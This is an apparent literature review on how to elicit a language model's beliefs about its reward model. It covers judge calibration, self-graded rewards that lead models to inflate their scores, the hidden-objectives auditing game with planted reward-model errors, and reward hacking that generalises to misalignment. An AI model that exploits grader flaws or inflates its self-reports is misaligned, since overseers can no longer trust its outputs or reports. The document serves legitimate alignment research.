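The language of a prompt and its answers can shift all the scores without changing which answer in each pair scores higher. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four language-model judges and four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian and French near the bottom. For two more recent judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the gaps were 0.55 to 1.28 points.

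The evaluators' choices within pairs mostly stayed above 90% accurate. But with a single cutoff for all languages, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed between languages by as much as 43 percentage points. In one example, a reward model compared two replies to a loaded question about free speech. It correctly preferred the one that challenged the premise in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse reply −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cutoff.

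A language model trained against one of these reward models would be correct to predict higher scores for Hindi, but this would be hard to learn from training that compares only answers to the same prompt. A study of variable names can avoid the issue by keeping both answers in a pair, including any comments, in the same language.

### Recalibrating on known scores

If the level or spread is wrong but the order is good, a researcher can *recalibrate* the predictions. This means running a sample of answers through the grader, fitting a rule that converts predicted scores into real ones, and applying the rule to new predictions. For the four programs at the start of this section, the best straight line is

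$$\text{corrected score} = 5.5 + 1.5\,(\text{predicted score} - 8)$$

It turns 8, 8, 9 and 7 into 5.5, 5.5, 7 and 4, which cuts the average error from 2.5 points to 0.25. The two 8s are still tied, and no rule that takes only the predicted score as input can separate them.

*Isotonic regression* is a more flexible rule that fits any curve that never reverses the order of the scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to align a panel of language models with doctors, based mainly on 300 expert scores of the models' diagnoses. It removed the average difference, but it also narrowed the range of the scores, because it raised them while the maximum stayed at 5. In the tests for *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), isotonic regression overfitted when the inputs took only a few distinct values, as predicted scores usually do. Platt scaling, which adjusts only a slope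 and an offset, was the most robust default.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tried 17 recalibration methods on four judges and five datasets. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after. Landesberg similarly found that order-preserving recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but did not improve best-of-N selection. Lyu and Thompson removed nearly all of their judges' average bias, yet the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise in the ratings, since only one worker rated each answer.

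Recalibration also needs the grader's scores for the kind of answer under study, because a correction learned from Python programs may fail on poems. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated predictions on a new task from unscored answers alone, because two graders could fit all the data the researcher has seen and still score the new task's answers differently. In their experiments, mostly with small open models predicting whether answers were correct, a rule fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. A simpler rule fitted on 16 scored answers from the new task did harm in 9%.

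Recalibrated predictions are useful for estimating an expensive grader's scores, but their overall level comes from the grader, not the model. A researcher studying the model's beliefs should also report the errors before recalibration. For example, if the model expected an 8 and the grader gave a 5, changing the 8 to a 5 hides the model's false belief.

### When the prediction becomes the reward

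Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting its scores accurately, but rewarding it for predicting high scores has a very different result. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

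Grade inflation was largest for summarising news articles. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grade had no effect on reward. The 0.55 gap may not be entirely overconfidence, because accuracy was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low on that. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the extra inflation must come from the link to reward. Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, for sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Mistral got 75% of simple sums right while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exaggerate its results at the same time.

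The inflated grade predicts the reward perfectly, since the model receives whatever number it writes, but it carries no information about the answer. Researchers who plan to interview a model about its grader should therefore keep its predicted scores out of its reward, or reward only their accuracy. Inflated rewards also harm training. In controlled tests, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that rewarding wrong answers harms a model's final performance more than failing to reward right ones.

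### Building scores from comparisons

Researchers can get scores from a model without asking for them directly. In *relative confidence estimation*, the model only makes comparisons, and an algorithm turns them into a score for each item. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) developed the method in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* to measure a model's confidence in its own answers. In earlier work, GPT-4 had given 0.9 for half of all questions when asked directly for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers instead showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. They repeated this for each question with up to 15 others chosen at random.

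They then treated the questions as players in a tournament and rated them with Elo, TrueSkill and the Bradley-Terry model. Elo, the chess rating system, raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is a surprise. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is. All three algorithms gave similar results.

The researchers let each model skip the questions it was least confident about, measured its accuracy on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible number of skips. Across five models from 2023 and 2024 and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, this average was 3.5 percentage points higher with scores built from comparisons than with direct scores. The gain was 1.7 points over a method that sampled several answers and direct scores and combined them, so part of the advantage came from asking more often. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most over direct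 scores (6.1 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least (1.1), apparently because its direct scores were already good. Asking GPT-4o to reason before each comparison made its results slightly worse.

The same procedure could rank a large set of answers by the scores the model expects its grader to give them, though nobody seems to have tried it. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) warns that studies using comparisons often don't properly test them against direct scoring, so a trial should include both methods. If the grader's scores have no common zero across prompts, each comparison would also have to be between answers to the same prompt.

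Scores built from paired choices rank the answers but don't show how good each one is on an absolute scale. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest is always 0 and the highest always 1, even if the model is confident about every answer. To convert them to the grader's scale, a researcher can include a few answers with known scores in the comparisons and recalibrate on those.

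## Tests on models with planted beliefs about reward

When an ordinary language model replies that its grader scores snake_case higher, a researcher can't check whether the model believes this. Running both programs through the grader shows only whether the reply is true. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by planting a belief with synthetic documents. If the training works, they know what a faithful report should contain.

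### Fifty-two invented errors

For the Anthropic study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One is that reward models rate Python code more highly when its variable names are in camelCase, which matches the Python pair exactly. Others are that they favour recipes containing chocolate and penalise health advice that suggests seeing a doctor.

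The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where these errors are real. In this world, an Oxford study had found the errors in more than 500 reward models from 20 companies, including Anthropic. The background text for the documents stressed that users do not share the reward models' preferences.

The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages. First, they trained it to predict the text of the documents. Next, they trained it on about 74,000 example answers, more than half of which exploited at least one of the errors. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that gave points for exploiting the errors.

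Exploiting the errors earned reward for only 47 of the 52. The researchers held out the other five, which included a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers and for extra verses about the task at the end of a poem. A model that had only learned the rewarded habits would not be expected to exploit these five.

### The knowledge test

Marks and colleagues wrote 67 multiple-choice questions to test whether the documents had taught the model about the errors. Of these, 29 were four-option questions about the errors themselves, such as which ingredient reward models favour in recipes. Another 17 were about the background, such as when the Oxford study appeared. In the remaining 21, the model saw two possible answers and had to choose the one reward models would rate higher.

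These 21 questions are pairwise choices about reward, each with a known correct reply. One shows the same Python program in snake_case and in camelCase, with the question "which Python code snippet would these models rate more highly?" The correct reply is camelCase, so a model that picked the better code would be wrong. The model also has to recognise camelCase in a program, which is harder than recalling the word.

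Marks and colleagues found that the model gave the correct option an average probability of 90% after training on the documents, compared with 42% for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. Guessing would average about 33% if the background questions also had four options. These averages combine all three kinds of question, including the 21 paired ones. Even if the entire shortfall from 100% came from the paired questions, the model would still have given the correct version an average probability of about 68% on them.

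One of the test's three weaknesses as a measure of reward beliefs is that the Python question begins by citing the 2024 Oxford study. The model may only be recalling what a document reported, without believing it. Leaving out the study's name would make this less likely.

The question also asks about reward models in general, not "your grader". The documents describe the errors as common across the industry, so a model could fairly easily infer that its own grader makes them too. But it could also answer all 21 questions correctly and still expect its own grader to be an exception.

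Finally, the planted errors mostly favour the worse or stranger answer. A model that had learned only that reward models favour odd answers could do well by always picking the odder one. Adding pairs with odd features that the documents never mention would expose this shortcut, because a model that wasn't using it should show no consistent preference on them.

### Knowing about an error and exploiting it

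Marks and colleagues also measured how often the model exploited the errors when writing its own answers. For each error, they calculated the share of answers in which the model exploited it, counting only answers where it could have, such as those containing a recipe. The table gives the averages, with margins of 2 to 4 percentage points.

| Stage | 47 reinforced errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
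| Before the documents | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because ordinary answers sometimes match an error by chance, as when a recipe really calls for chocolate. Training on the documents made the model far better at answering questions about the errors but left its behaviour almost unchanged. From the 90% result alone, someone might have expected the model to write camelCase whenever it could.

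However, the training method partly explains the gap. In the first stage, the researchers began every document with a tag, so the model learned to produce that kind of text mainly when the tag was present. They note that the tag kept the 21% figure low, and that exploitation does rise after training on the documents without the tag. Højmark and colleagues dropped a similar tag from their training because models trained with it partly suppressed the planted facts when it was absent. The 21% figure therefore doesn't show that a belief about reward alone has no effect on behaviour.

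The rise in exploitation of the held-out errors is better evidence that beliefs can affect behaviour, since the simulated reward model gave no points for exploiting them. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, the exploitation rate reached only 20%, so most of the rise to 45% depended on the documents' content. A manual check found that a few of the example answers exploited held-out errors by mistake. But the rate also rose without the example answers, so these mistakes can't fully explain the rise.

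The later training evidently made the model more likely to act on information it already had, much as Højmark and colleagues found with the later o3 checkpoints.

A planted belief can also pass a much wider set of tests without having the expected effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task) as compatible with good behaviour. After training, the model expressed this view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it when challenged. It also judged its own reward-hacking answers more favourably.

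The researchers next used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Earlier work had found that models which learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated settings, and that telling them during training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this. Models trained on the documents ended up more misaligned than models that had not seen them, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had changed the model's view of cheating, they should have protected against misalignment. Saying in the prompt that the cheating was acceptable did protect against it.

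Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In a separate test, when documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, models that learned to hack adopted those positions. Planting a preference for camelCase may involve both creating an association and overriding one, because the Oxford study is new to the model, but the model probably already expects graders to reward conventional code.

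### A new preference in the prompt

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the model would act on a reward-model preference that was absent from its training. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as one for code blocks even where they serve no purpose. They then asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer followed the preference.

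A model might follow any preference it has just read about, so the researchers repeated the test with the same preferences attributed to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and people learning English. The score was the rate at which the model followed preferences attributed to reward models, minus its average rate for these four groups. This applies the idea of the framing contrast to behaviour instead of stated beliefs. Five of the features, including bulleted lists and parentheses, appeared in both a liked and a disliked version, which helps to distinguish following a preference from writing more of whatever the article mentioned.

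The score was close to zero for the original model and after training on the documents, then rose during the later training. It also rose, though by less on average, in the version that wasn't trained on the documents. Marks and colleagues are unsure why. Because some of the rise came from the later training alone, the score can't measure only the planted belief.

### A self-rating of 8.5

The study also includes one numeric self-rating, from an exercise in which four teams tried to work out what was unusual about the final model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the training data and found the documents. The fourth could only query the model. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, but the team never found the cause.

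The model's 8.5 rating of its own sycophancy didn't help, partly because sycophancy usually means flattering or agreeing with users, whereas this model was trying to please reward models. A single rating also can't show which features are involved, and 8.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would rate itself.

This doesn't show that absolute scores are worse than choices, because the team asked about the model's character rather than the score a grader would give a particular answer. If the team had asked for predicted scores on the two Python programs, a higher score for the one using camelCase would have been a much more specific clue. But with either predicted scores or a pairwise choice, the team would first have had to suspect that variable names mattered.

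Training can also make a model less willing to disclose what it believes about its reward, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the belief.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but no tag. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely. Each answer's score was the number of planted errors it exploited.

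This training increased exploitation of both the reinforced and the held-out errors, so the main result doesn't depend on one model or on the tag. Training only on the high-scoring answers also increased exploitation of the reinforced errors, but it reduced exploitation of the held-out ones to below the level seen after training on the documents. The researchers suspect that some of the example answers didn't exploit held-out errors where it was possible, which would have taught the model not to exploit them.

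The test with news articles gave a much weaker result than in the original study. The Llama model followed new preferences only slightly more when the article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to others, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original study, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. So a model can act on planted beliefs about reward, including ones that training never reinforced, without readily acting on a new one given in its prompt.

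Sheshadri and colleagues released the model and its training data. Anyone with enough computing power can now ask it for both choices and scores.

### Whether a correct reply shows self-knowledge

A correct reply about reward may come from what the model knows about itself, or from information any other model could use equally well. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell these apart in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict features of its own behaviour, such as whether it would choose the option that makes more money, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second model does, it must be using something the shared training data didn't contain.

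Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. This advantage in self-prediction disappeared on a task closer to reward beliefs, predicting whether a model would change its answer after a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" There, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The models also did no better than always guessing the most common reply when predicting features of their long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

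Later results conflict. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of self-prediction task with no special training. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which is an easier test than beating the best outside predictor.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage on a task that resembles a feature effect. They edited prompts, measured whether the edits changed a model's behaviour, and trained models to predict the result. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" nearly eliminated one model's mistake about what the function returned. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict such effects on themselves and on each other. For both models, the other model predicted the effects as well as the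 model itself did.

A model may also seem to know about itself when it is only reading its own output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests this with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Models wrote a sentence and judged their own temperature, while other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models had no advantage in judging themselves. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Similarly, a model that always writes camelCase could infer from its own code that its grader rewards camelCase.

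Outperforming another model on an introspection test may not be enough to show introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only a numerical representation of the input matched the models' performance on the introspection tests the paper examined.

By this standard, the 90% on the knowledge test is not evidence of self-knowledge. Any capable model trained on the same documents should be able to answer the questions, and a model given the documents in its prompt might too. The result can still be useful to an engineer looking for flaws in a reward model, who only needs the answers to be correct. The grader is outside the model, so a belief about it can be accurate without introspection.

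To show that a model learned about its grader from being trained against it, a researcher needs two comparisons:

- The same base model without that training should answer the same questions. If it does equally well, the replies reflect general knowledge about graders.
- Another model should answer after reading a large sample of the trained model's answers. If it does equally well, the trained model may be inferring the grader's preferences from its own habits.

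The five held-out errors can also help show whether a model's answers come from the documents or from the rewards it received in training. According to the documents, reward models reward these errors, but the simulated reward model in Marks and colleagues' training neither rewarded nor penalized them. For the model they trained, questions about "reward models" and "your grader" therefore have different correct answers on those five errors. A model that picks the version with the error for both questions is probably relying on the documents. One that picks it for reward models but predicts that its own grader would score both versions equally may have learned something from training, although the absence of a reward is hard to detect.

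### The missing experiment

To compare the two formats directly, researchers would need to ask one model with planted beliefs for both choices and scores, about both its own grader and human raters. The existing documents are not quite enough for this. They describe which answers reward models rate higher but not by how much, so even a model that fully believed them would have no basis for predicting a 7 rather than an 8.

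New documents would therefore need to describe the grader's scale and the size of each effect. Suppose they describe a grader that gives a typical correct program 6 out of 10 and adds a point for camelCase, and human raters who also give it 6 but add a point for snake_case. The correct replies are then as follows.

| Question | Your grader | A human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Which program would be preferred? | camelCase | snake_case |
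| What score would the camelCase program get? | 7 | 6 |
| What score would the snake_case program get? | 6 | 7 |

The documents could cover 40 features, of which 15 raise the grader's score, 15 lower it and 10 have no effect. The features that change the score could do so by a quarter of a point to two points. Human raters should agree with the grader on some features and disagree on others, so that a model can't answer correctly by always giving opposite replies for the two. The questions should not mention the documents or any study in them.

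Ten minimal pairs for each of the 40 features would make 400 pairs. Both formats take two questions per pair, since the choice is asked in both orders and each answer's score is asked for separately. Asking about both the grader and human raters brings the total to 3,200 questions. Ten pairs are too few to measure a small effect reliably for any one feature, but the comparison between formats would draw on all 40 features.

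As Højmark and colleagues did, the researcher should train two copies of the model on opposite claims about each feature that has an effect. Let $E_c$ be the log-odds of choosing camelCase in the copy that read that the grader rewards it, and $E_s$ the log-odds of choosing camelCase in the copy that read the reverse. The effect of the planted belief is

$$B = \frac{E_c - E_s}{2}$$

If the copies choose camelCase 45% and 14% of the time, the log-odds are about −0.2 and −1.8, so $B$ is 0.8. The documents moved the choice substantially, but not enough to overcome the model's own leaning toward snake_case, which is the average of the two log-odds, −1.0. Both copies therefore still pick snake_case more often, and a researcher with only the first copy might wrongly conclude that the planting had failed. The same subtraction works for differences between predicted scores.

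The 10 features with no effect would test whether side-by-side comparison creates preferences. According to the documents, the grader is indifferent to these features, so if the model consistently picks one version in these pairs but gives both versions the same score, its choices are wrong. If the model's choices get the direction of the quarter-point effects right while its scores tie, the model has a real belief that its scores don't reflect. The larger effects would show whether either format can distinguish a feature worth half a point from one worth two.

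The researcher should also have each copy write programs without mentioning graders and record how often it uses each feature. This would show whether choices or scores better predict what the model does. Results from Marks and colleagues suggest that neither may predict it well until the model has had some training that rewards acting on the beliefs.

Beliefs planted by documents may be easier for a model to report than beliefs learned from reward. Marks and colleagues caution that models may struggle to put into words information that their training data never stated. The experiment therefore also needs a version of the model that sees no documents about the 40 preferences and is instead trained with reinforcement learning against a simulated grader that has them. The researcher would still know the grader's correct scores, but could not be certain what the model had come to believe. This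 version is closer to a real model in training, and the format that works better on the document-trained model may not work better on it.
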